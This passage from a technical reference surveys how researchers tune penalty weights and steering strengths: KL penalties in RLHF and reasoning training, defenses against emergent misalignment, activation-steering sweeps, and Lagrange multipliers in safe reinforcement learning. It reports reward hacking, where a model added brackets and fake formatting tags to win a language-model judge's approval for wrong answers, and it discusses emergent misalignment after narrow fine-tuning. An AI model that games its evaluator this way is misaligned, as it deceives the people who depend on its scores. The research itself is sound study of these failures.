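| Ouyang and colleagues | following instructions, 1.3B to 175B | 0 to 2 | 0.02 |
| Çağatan and Akgün | summaries, 1B to 6.9B | 0.05 only | 0.05 |
| *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | summaries, 1B | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.06 |
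| same paper | summaries with resets, 1B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| same paper | following instructions, 1.5B | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.1 |

This doesn't show that the best coefficient has risen since 2022, because the projects used different reward models and training algorithms. They also applied the penalty differently. The gradient-regularization experiments added it to the training loss, while the other two projects subtracted it from the reward. The later work also didn't retest the old recommendation, since all the values it used were above 0.02.

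### Tuning a replacement for the KL penalty

Gradient regularization is a proposed alternative to the KL penalty. It penalizes how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters, because a proxy reward is often wrong at its sharp peaks. Training can then move the model any distance from its starting point, as long as the reward is flat where the model ends up.

The method has its own weight, γ, which the researchers had to tune for RLHF, just as they had to tune β. To estimate steepness, the method nudges the parameters and recalculates the gradient. The researchers normally reused the answers they had already sampled and nudged only the main layers of the model. They also tested some variations on a one-billion-parameter model, with one seed per result. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat a reference summary.

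| Version | γ = 0.0003 | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.003 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | **58.4** | 55.5 | 47.6 |
| Reused answers, reweighted | 52.2 | 49.4 | **54.6** | 42.9 |
| New answers | **53.0** | 49.3 | 48.5 | 39.3 |
| All parameters nudged | 48.9 | 49.1 | **53.6** | 47.0 |

Small changes to the method changed the best tested γ by up to a factor of ten. Some of this is probably noise, since the second row falls, rises and falls again, which is hard to explain otherwise. Parabolas fitted to each row against log γ peak at about 0.0016, 0.001, 0.0003 and 0.0017, so three of the four versions roughly agree. But with noise of 2 points per run, we couldn't distinguish the last two curves from straight lines, and only the first two would have bounded Fieller intervals (this reference's calculation).

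For reasoning tasks, the researchers didn't tune β or γ. They reused what they call conservative values from RLHF, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.001. Their best γ for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on instruction-following had been 0.03, thirty times larger. Because they didn't tune the weights for reasoning, nobody knows how much better either penalty would have done there with its own best weight.

### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

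GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers use to train models to reason, originally included a KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of two 2025 models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, removed it, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it. The argument for removing it is that it slows learning, and that there is less need to keep the model near its starting point when a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution.

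The paper's results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, support this argument when a program checks the answers, but show that it can fail badly when another language model checks them. Both checkers had access to the correct answers. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Who checks the answers | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
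|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With a program as checker, a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.05 lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, well beyond the spread over three seeds. With a language model as checker and no penalty, the larger model ended up solving almost no problems, and the same coefficient prevented this collapse. The researchers saw the smaller model add brackets and made-up formatting tags, which raised the judge's scores for wrong answers. The best β may well be zero when a program checks the answers, but it clearly isn't when a language model does, although the models and the problems are the same.

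How easily a model can fool the checker seems to matter. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to score GSM8K answers, but its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was much stronger than the 1.5-billion-parameter one above. With no KL penalty, training raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy was 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, each averaged over three seeds. The drop from 90.7% to 87.7% is within the noise, but the largest penalty left the model less accurate than before training.

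### Choosing a weight against emergent misalignment

The mathematics runs were a side experiment in Kaczér and colleagues' study of *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer can cause it by accident. The researchers therefore looked for defenses that a company could build into the training.

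One defense added a KL penalty, with weight λ, to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty grows as the fine-tuned model's word probabilities on the customer's training examples move away from the original model's. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on subtly harmful examples about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked it general questions, and another language model judged the answers. They also tested it on the subject of its training, where they counted harmful answers as a sign that fine-tuning still worked, because a defense that blocks all learning would be useless to customers.

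They tried five values of λ, with one run each. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions (lower is better), and the second is the percentage on the trained subject (higher means fine-tuning had more effect).

| λ | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
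| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

The researchers chose a weight of 0.1 because it cut general misalignment by more than 90% while preserving some learning. They acknowledge that the right choice depends on the goal. A company that cared only about general misalignment would choose 0.3.

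The best weight also depends on the data. For code, 0.03 seems better than 0.1 because it keeps almost all the learning and protects nearly as well. Judging by the rounding of the percentages, each model probably gave about 2,400 answers, of which roughly 13 were misaligned at 0.03 and 9 at 0.1. For law, 0.03 removes only about a quarter of the misalignment.

On legal data, the chosen weight, λ = 0.1, meets even the 90% criterion in only one of the two results the researchers report. The criterion requires general misalignment below 2.53%, and the rate was 2.96% in the sweep and 2.21% in the main comparison.

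They then used a KL weight of 0.1 on a 32-billion-parameter model without a new sweep. General misalignment fell by 86% on legal data, from 40.8% to 5.8%, and by more than 90% on the other three subjects. The weight transferred fairly well, although the regret is unknown because they tried no other weight at that size.

### Altered arithmetic and Faroese

A company would apply the defense to every customer, and most customers have harmless data. So Kaczér and colleagues tested how the same weight, 0.1, affected ordinary learning.

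One task was arithmetic in four tiers. In tier 0, the symbols have their usual meanings. In tier 1, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 is 8. By tier 3, all four symbols have changed meaning. The other task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in training data. Each score is the percentage of answers that were exactly correct in a single run.

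| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, tier 0 | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Arithmetic, tier 1 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic, tier 2 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic, tier 3 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the altered symbols, but it did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned model on normal arithmetic and slightly better on Faroese. The Faroese gain is probably not due to chance, because five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7. However, the published repeats don't include the KL penalty.

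The model scored about zero on both Faroese and the altered symbols before fine-tuning, so its initial score can't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from how much probability the original model gave to some other answer. After "4 + 2 =" it gives almost all of its probability to 6, and the penalty for moving that probability to 8 is very large. For a Faroese question, the original model is unlikely to put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer. The correct Faroese answers are also extracts from the passage, and the model could already copy text, so fine-tuning may mostly have had to teach it which words to pick and how to present them.

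A small calculation (this reference's own) makes the idea more precise. Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability of q, and fine-tuning changes that to p. If the penalty measures divergence from the trained model to the original, as in RLHF, the loss on that answer is

−log p + λ · [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting its slope to zero gives

λp · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))] = 1.

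The new answer wins when p is above one half, which requires

λ < 2 / log((1 − q)/q).

| Original probability of the new answer | Largest λ at which the new answer wins | Final probability at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.44 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 89% |
| 1 in a million | 0.14 | 69% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.097 | 48% |

A weight of 0.1 therefore hardly affects an answer that was unlikely, but it can block one that was almost impossible. An altered sum needs several such answers in a row, which makes a correct result even rarer. The calculation doesn't fully explain scores of exactly zero, but it describes where training would eventually settle, and these models saw each example only once.

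The same formula predicts that the model would learn the altered symbols at λ = 0.03, though nobody has tested this. But at that weight, the model trained on legal data still gave misaligned answers to 18% of general questions. A company that lowered the weight for the sake of one customer would lose much of its protection against another customer's data.

Mixing in other data avoided this conflict, much as mixing in pretraining text had repaired damage to InstructGPT that the KL penalty could not. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of ordinary chat examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. Averaged over the four subjects, general misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.0%, compared with 1.6% for the KL penalty. The model learned its training subject as well as before, and also learned the altered arithmetic. However, about 13% of its general answers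 were incoherent, compared with about 1% with the KL penalty and 18% with no defense.

Another defense added a direction associated with evil behavior to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training would change the parameters less in that direction. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 5 and chose 5, which gave the strongest protection but was also the highest value they tried. It cut general misalignment to 0.8% and raised the Faroese score to 48.8. In the reinforcement-learning runs on GSM8K, however, the same strength reduced accuracy to 38.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before any training.

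## How strongly to steer a model's activations

The last of Kaczér and colleagues' defenses added a direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning. Activation steering usually happens after training, by adding α times a direction v to the activations at a chosen layer while the model answers. Trying another strength α then only requires generating and judging some answers.

The steering direction can be the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, or it can come from a classifier that separates the two sets. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts. Researchers can add a feature's direction to the activations or hold the feature at a fixed value, which is called clamping.

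In 2024 Anthropic showed that turning up one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested steering as a way to reduce social bias. The term "sweet spot" comes from that work and means a range of steering strengths that changes the model's behavior without much damage to its other abilities. Later researchers have tried to explain why such a range exists and to locate it.

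### A linear gain and a quadratic cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, propose that when the steering strength α is small, behavior improves in proportion to α while helpfulness falls in proportion to α². Weak steering would therefore improve behavior more than it reduces helpfulness.

They score behavior as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so B runs from −1 to 1. They assume that steering raises the scores of aligned answers relative to misaligned ones by at least a fixed amount per unit of strength. The odds of an aligned answer then grow at least exponentially, which gives

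B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + artanh B₀),

where B₀ is the behavior score without steering and k measures how well the direction separates the two kinds of answer. This curve is S-shaped. Its slope at zero is k(1 − B₀²), and it levels off as B approaches 1.

Helpfulness is P, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that steering acts as random noise, raising the scores of some answers and lowering others. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises the score of one by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, so the first wrong answer's weight is multiplied by 1.65 and the second's by 0.61. The average is 1.13, so wrong answers gain overall. For small changes this excess grows with the square of the change, and the resulting bound is

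P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · q · (1 + c²α²/2)),

where P₀ is the probability without steering, c measures the noise per unit of strength, and q is a factor between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound.

The researchers steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and the safety-trained chat version toward them. In both cases the behavior score followed an S-shaped curve, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. The probability of correct answers on three MMLU subjects was highest near zero strength and fell slowly at first as steering grew stronger in either direction.

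These results support the shapes of the curves more than the values of the constants. Fitting the behavior curves gave k between 0.5 and 3 and c between 0.33 and 0.66, while estimating them directly from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4 for both. A developer therefore still needs a sweep to choose a steering strength for a new model, and can't yet calculate it from measurements of k and c.

### The best strength under a weighted score

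Suppose a developer wants to maximize P + wB, where w is the value of behavior relative to helpfulness. If we treat both bounds as exact, set q to 1 and keep only the linear gain and the quadratic cost, the score changes by

wk(1 − B₀²) · α − P₀(1 − P₀)c²/2 · α².

Setting its slope to zero gives

α* = wk(1 − B₀²) / (P₀(1 − P₀)c²).

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve for overoptimization, so doubling the best strength would lose the entire gain. But the formula can give an α* far outside the range where it holds. For example, k = 1, c = 0.5, P₀ = 0.5 and B₀ = −0.5 give α* = 12w. The table compares this value with the best strength on the full curves (this reference's calculation).

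| Weight on behavior, w | Best strength, simple formula | Best strength, full curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.5 |

At w = 1, the simple formula implies that behavior improves by 9 points, but the scale leaves room for only 1.5. On the full curves, behavior stops improving soon after a strength of 2, so giving it ten times the weight only doubles the best strength. Developers who disagree about the weight might therefore agree fairly closely on the strength.

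The formula errs in the other direction, giving too low a strength, when a model almost never behaves well to begin with. If B₀ is −0.99 and w is 0.3, it gives a strength of 0.1. On the full curves, the score has a small peak near 0.1, then dips before climbing to a much higher peak near 4.1. It dips because the S-shaped curve is almost flat at first, so a moderate push reduces helpfulness before it changes behavior much. A sweep that stopped at a strength of 1 would make steering look hardly worth using.

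The calculation also treats the bounds as exact, but Wolf and colleagues prove only that behavior is at least as good as one curve and that helpfulness is at most as good as the other. Because one is a lower bound and the other an upper bound, a weighted sum of the two doesn't limit the true score in either direction. The calculation is useful for seeing how the optimum depends on k, c and w, but any recommendation has to come from measured curves.

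### What happens as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived such curves for a simplified language model, then measured them on eleven actual models. They steered toward 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and sycophancy. At each strength they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. They also measured the change in cross-entropy (the language-model loss) on a million tokens of web text.

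The presence of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, in agreement with Wolf and colleagues. At some layers, however, the most likely next token became a punctuation mark and the text became incoherent before the concept was fully established.

Loss was lowest near zero strength and rose on both sides. The theory predicts this for a reason that doesn't require random noise. A perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, and near a minimum a small step in any direction has almost no effect. The first noticeable term is therefore quadratic:

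change in loss ≈ (V/2) · α²,

where V measures how unevenly the steering direction raises and lowers the scores of different tokens. A direction that affects all likely tokens equally would cost nothing, but it wouldn't steer either.

The two theories differ at large strengths. Wolf and colleagues' bound on helpfulness keeps falling toward zero, roughly as 1/α², while Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the loss should level off. Models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, so a very large αv outweighs everything else, and the model gives the same output probabilities whatever the prompt. Their measurements show this plateau. A parabola fitted across the whole range would therefore be wrong at both ends, and any fit of how much steering harms performance should use only small strengths.

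Useful steering strengths may already lie outside the quadratic range. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for a feature that would make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tried clamping the candidates, and chose the one with the strongest effect. The table gives percentages, with refusals measured on the Wild Guard prompt set.

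| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |

At a steering strength of 10, MMLU fell by 10.2 points. If the loss grew with the square of the strength, it would be 14.7 points at 12, but it was 32.8. For GSM8K, the quadratic prediction at 12 is 18.0 points, and the actual loss was 46.9. Between these two strengths, the loss grew roughly with the sixth or seventh power of the strength. Two measurements are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but they show that a curve fitted at low strengths could badly underestimate the damage at slightly higher ones.

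O'Brien and colleagues call 10 the optimal balance and suggest 12 where safety matters more. The choice of 10 depends on giving more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If the two count equally, the unsteered model does slightly better than the one clamped at 10, even before counting the lost capability. The safety instruction also reduced the success of multi-turn attacks from 55.9% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% for clamping at 12, with almost no loss in MMLU. A steering sweep should therefore include a strength of zero and a well-written prompt as options.

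### The highest strength that keeps text coherent

Many researchers set a minimum quality and steer as hard as it allows, instead of weighting the two objectives. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, for example by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens, and searching only below that strength. They then recommend maximizing the presence of the concept while keeping the rise in loss below a chosen threshold. If the concept keeps getting stronger with α, the best strength is the highest one within the limit.

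The sweep therefore has to find where a quality curve crosses a threshold, rather than fit a peak. If coherence falls by m points per unit of strength near the threshold, an error of e points in measured coherence shifts the chosen strength by e/m. A steeper decline makes the limit easier to locate, but overshooting it by a given amount loses more coherence.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models toward 36 writing styles, such as sarcasm or rhyme. For each style, they tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, testing each combination on five questions. Among the combinations whose coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one with the strongest style, then tried nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.

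Five questions are too few for steps that fine. Suppose the coherence of single answers has a standard deviation of 15 points and falls by 20 points per unit of strength. An average over five answers then has a standard error of 6.7 points, which makes the crossing point uncertain by about 0.3. If the fine search used as few questions as the coarse one, it was mostly choosing between neighbors at random. (Both numbers in this example are invented.)

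The strengths also couldn't be combined. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two styles at once, each at its own tuned strength, average coherence was 36.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.0 for Llama 3.1 8B with their best-known method of keeping the two directions from overlapping. The quadratic model predicts this kind of problem. If each direction alone causes the maximum allowed loss of quality, two unrelated directions together cause twice that loss. Staying within the limit would require dividing each strength by √2, or by √n for n directions.

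A larger study, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), shows a different weakness of coherence limits. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave models malicious system prompts that told them to hide their own mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. Their rule was to maximize the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under a good system prompt.

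On Llama-3.3-70B, adding a fixed vector raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100, with coherence at 89, well within the limit. But the same strength lowered the model's MMLU score by about 13 points. The judge scored coherence by fluency, grammar and structure, and a model can write fluently while getting facts wrong, so a developer who cares about knowledge needs a separate limit for it.

A steering strength that is safe for one answer can also be too high for a conversation. In compassion steering, single answers stayed coherent with the fixed vector, but coherence declined over ten turns. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%.

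### Whether a strength carries over to another model

Herbster and colleagues repeated their sweeps on Qwen3.6-27B and compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens on the misaligned side of a boundary that a classifier has learned. Target steering moves those tokens to a fixed point on the aligned side, and mirror steering reflects them across the boundary. The units of strength differ between methods, so strengths are comparable only within a row. An asterisk marks the highest strength tried.

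| Trait and method | Llama: layer | Llama: strength | Llama: trait score | Qwen: layer | Qwen: strength | Qwen: trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, uniform | 26 | 4 | 75 | 32 | 5* | 80 |
| Honesty, target | 26 | 36* | 77 | 32 | 36* | 66 |
| Honesty, mirror | 26 | 4* | 62 | 32 | 4* | 54 |
| Compassion, uniform | 29 | 2 | 78 | 32 | 3 | 71 |
| Compassion, target | 29 | 24 | 75 | 32 | 24 | 77 |
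| Compassion, mirror | 29 | 3 | 71 | 32 | 4* | 78 |

The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama's 80 layers and halfway through Qwen's 64, so neither the layer number nor the relative depth carried over from one model to the other. Herbster and colleagues conclude that each new model needs its own sweep over layers.

The strengths look more stable, but half of the twelve are at the top of the tested range, so those optima are not bracketed. For honesty on Qwen, coherence was still 92 or 93 at the chosen strengths, far above the limit of about 86. The end of the grid determined those strengths, and the rule might have chosen higher ones if the grid had included them. Two methods can appear to have the same optimum on two models merely because both sweeps stopped at the same strength.

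Some comparisons between methods did hold on both models. Steering the prompt as well as the answer beat steering only the answer in all twelve combinations of model, trait and method. Mirror steering was the weakest of the three methods for honesty on both models. For compassion, however, the ranking of the three methods reversed between models, with uniform steering first on Llama and last on Qwen.

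Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one steering strength for each method and model, then kept it fixed through a series of tests. They selected it on separate calibration data from several behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy. For three methods, they tried every even number from −2 to 24. They chose 20 for all three methods on two Llama 2 models and Qwen2.5-7B, but 2 for all three on Gemma-7B. A developer who reused 20 on Gemma-7B would be steering at ten times the strength selected for that model.

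All nine results are the same value from a grid of 14, so they are unlikely to be nine separately located peaks. The curves may be nearly flat around 20, or the researchers may have preferred a shared value when several did about equally well. Their rule for near-ties favored stable regions over isolated spikes. The grid's only values above 20 are 22 and 24, so the sweep provides little evidence about higher values.

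Even on the model it was chosen for, a strength of 20 could be a poor choice for a particular behavior. On questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the target answer 58% of the time without steering. A strength of 20 reduced this to 28% when the direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which the two sets of activations differ. The grid included zero, so the regret for this behavior was at least 30 points. With a classifier's direction, the same strength raised the rate from 58% to 88%.

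The formal selection rule also left out capability. At the chosen strength, steering along the principal-component direction lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MMLU accuracy by 14 points on average and its score on RACE, a reading test, by 20. A rule that limited capability loss would probably have led to a lower strength.

Strengths tuned on one task can also work poorly on another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their strengths on short general questions and then asked the models to write emails and summaries. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although the tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because a different model judged the emails and summaries on a different scale. Honesty steering did better when Herbster and colleagues reused their Llama strengths on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Honesty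 rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, but they didn't compare other strengths there, so the regret is unknown.

### Measuring strength against the size of activations

Part of the disagreement between strengths is a matter of units. The size of the push is α times the length of v, and its effect depends on how large the activations already are. A more comparable measure is the relative strength,

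ρ = α · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the activations at that layer.

Suppose v has length 1 and α is 7.5. In a layer where activations have a typical length of 15, ρ is 0.5. If v is at right angles to the activations, they rotate by about 27 degrees. In another model, with activations of length 150, the same α gives a ρ of 0.05 and a rotation of about 3 degrees, which might have no visible effect. Matching the first model would take an α of 75. Since models rescale activations before using them, the rotation is likely to matter more than the length of the added vector.

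The length of the steering vector can cause equally large differences. In one experiment, Subbiah and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to length 1 and used strengths of 30 and 58 at two layers of Qwen, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama. They set each strength to twice the average length of the original vectors at that layer rather than tuning it, so the sevenfold difference in α between the models represents the same multiple of that average length.

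The same effect may explain part of Ding and colleagues' results. Their fourth method adds the average difference between two sets of activations, and its selected strength was 1 on all four models, including Gemma-7B. This average difference is larger in a model with larger activations, so it may already correct for much of the variation between models. But they tested only strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 for this method, so the true optima could still differ considerably.

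Herbster and colleagues' uniform method also has a built-in scale, in which a strength of 1 moves activations by the average gap between aligned and misaligned answers. The strengths selected on Llama and Qwen differed by only one grid step (4 and 5 for honesty, 2 and 3 for compassion). The strengths for honesty were still about twice those for compassion. Normalizing therefore seems to bring the selected strengths for different models closer together, but it doesn't produce one strength for every trait. None of these projects tested this directly by sweeping the same traits on many models and comparing how widely the optima spread in raw and relative units.

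*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Anthropic's Golden Gate experiment with an open model, estimated the best steering strength for Llama 3.1 8B at about half the typical length of the activations, with a narrow range of good values. Judges scored the answers for mentioning the tower, following instructions and fluency, and the best strength was the one with the highest harmonic mean of the three scores. Even with 50 prompts per strength, the curve of this mean against strength was very noisy. At the chosen strength the model scored 0.44 out of 2, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower.

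The right strength also changed with the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single strength worked for both questions, and dividing by the layer's typical activation length can't help, because that rescales both strengths by the same factor.

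Methods that adjust the steering for each token might avoid this problem. Herbster and colleagues found that target and mirror steering worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than uniform steering, so a badly chosen strength did less harm. These methods can still correct the wrong tokens. On Llama, many ordinary tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, and target steering for honesty lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%.

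## Penalty weights in safe reinforcement learning

Several of the steering sweeps maximized a trait while keeping coherence above a limit. Safe reinforcement learning builds a similar limit into training. An agent, such as a simulated robot, earns reward for doing its task and incurs cost for unsafe events, such as touching a hazard or moving too fast. The goal of training is to find the policy (the rule by which the agent chooses actions) with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most a limit d.

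The usual method turns the limit into a penalty. If R is a policy's average reward per episode and C is its average cost, the Lagrangian is

L = R − λ · (C − d),

where the weight λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. A developer can fix λ before training. The term λd is then a constant, so the limit no longer affects which policy wins, and training simply maximizes the weighted score R − λC. Alternatively, training can adjust λ as it goes:

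λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty then grows while the agent breaks the limit and shrinks while it stays below.

On a smooth frontier, the policy that maximizes R − λC lies where allowing one more unit of cost would raise reward by λ units. The right λ for a given cost limit is therefore the slope of the frontier at that limit, which nobody knows before training.

### Policies that no fixed weight selects

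A cost limit, like the capability floor in the first section's example, can select a policy that no fixed λ would. Suppose an agent has three possible policies and the cost limit is 25.

| Policy | Cost | Reward | R − λC at λ = 1.9 | R − λC at λ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | **−0.5** |
| Moderate | 20 | 30 | −8.0 | −12.0 |
| Reckless | 45 | 90 | **4.5** | −4.5 |

Moderate is the best policy within the limit, but it beats careful only if λ is below 1.33 and reckless only if λ is above 2.4. No λ meets both conditions, so a sweep over λ, however fine, would jump from reckless to careful at λ = 2. This happens because a straight line from careful to reckless passes above moderate, reaching a reward of 40 at a cost of 20. A frontier that dips below such a line is called non-convex.

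Adjusting λ during training doesn't produce the moderate policy either. When λ is below 2, the agent follows the reckless policy and exceeds the limit by 20, so λ rises. When λ is above 2, the agent follows the careful policy and stays 20 below the limit, so λ falls. The agent eventually spends half its time on each policy, with an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 50. This mixture is better than the moderate policy if the limit applies only to the average, but if the limit applies to every episode, the mixture breaks it half the time. A developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either the reckless policy or the careful one.

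Penalizing only the cost above the limit does select moderate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this with a fixed weight κ in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. In the example, the score becomes R − κ · max(0, C − 25), and moderate wins at every κ above 3. Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem that any κ at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution as the original constrained problem. In theory, then, κ only has to be large enough, and there is no single best value to find. They used κ = 5 on six tasks, from robot control to driving. Because the penalty alone could still leave unsafe actions, they added a second stage that corrects each action before the agent takes it, so their success doesn't show that κ = 5 was enough by itself.

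### How the best multiplier varies between tasks

The most thorough sweep of λ comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In an expanded 2026 version, they trained agents on eight simulated tasks at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds each. For each task, they plotted reward and cost as functions of λ (a λ profile) and read off the λ where the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit.

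| Task | Best λ at a limit of 25 | Best λ at a second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At the same limit, the best λ varied by a factor of six between tasks. Differences in units don't explain this, because the researchers had rescaled the training signal so that λ = 1 gave reward and cost equal influence in every task. Changing the limit affected the best λ as much as changing the task did. For Hopper, it moved the best λ by a factor of 16, to a value below the tested range.

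Even with this much data, the chosen values often missed their targets. In the last four tasks, robots run under a speed limit. When the cost limit was 25, runs at the chosen fixed λ had average costs between 0.5 and 6.3, which is far more cautious than necessary. For Ant, the fixed λ gave an average reward of −2,602, while two adaptive methods each averaged more than 3,300. When the cost limit was 400, three of the four fixed values of λ gave costs above it. The spacing of the grid can't explain these misses, since neighboring values of λ were only about 21% apart. The results varied widely between seeds, and smoothing such noisy curves can easily misplace the point where cost crosses the limit.

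The adaptive methods came closer, with average costs between 16.8 and 29.8 on the same four tasks at a limit of 25. They also need far less compute, since an adaptive method covers the same number of seeds with ten runs per task and limit, while the fixed-λ sweep took 250 runs per task, or 2,000 in total, at about 23 processor-core hours each.

Hopper's frontier also appears to be non-convex. Reward rises steeply with cost up to about 25, slowly from 25 to 300, and steeply again after that. A perfect optimizer with a fixed λ would skip much of the middle range. The fixed-λ runs did produce results there, probably because training is imperfect, but a developer couldn't count on getting them.

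### One selection rule in five environments

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a multiplier λ to agents that have finished training. The agent faces an unfamiliar task for 10 to 50 episodes and improves by drawing on earlier episodes, while its parameters stay fixed. It also predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The method multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so actions with higher predicted costs become less likely.

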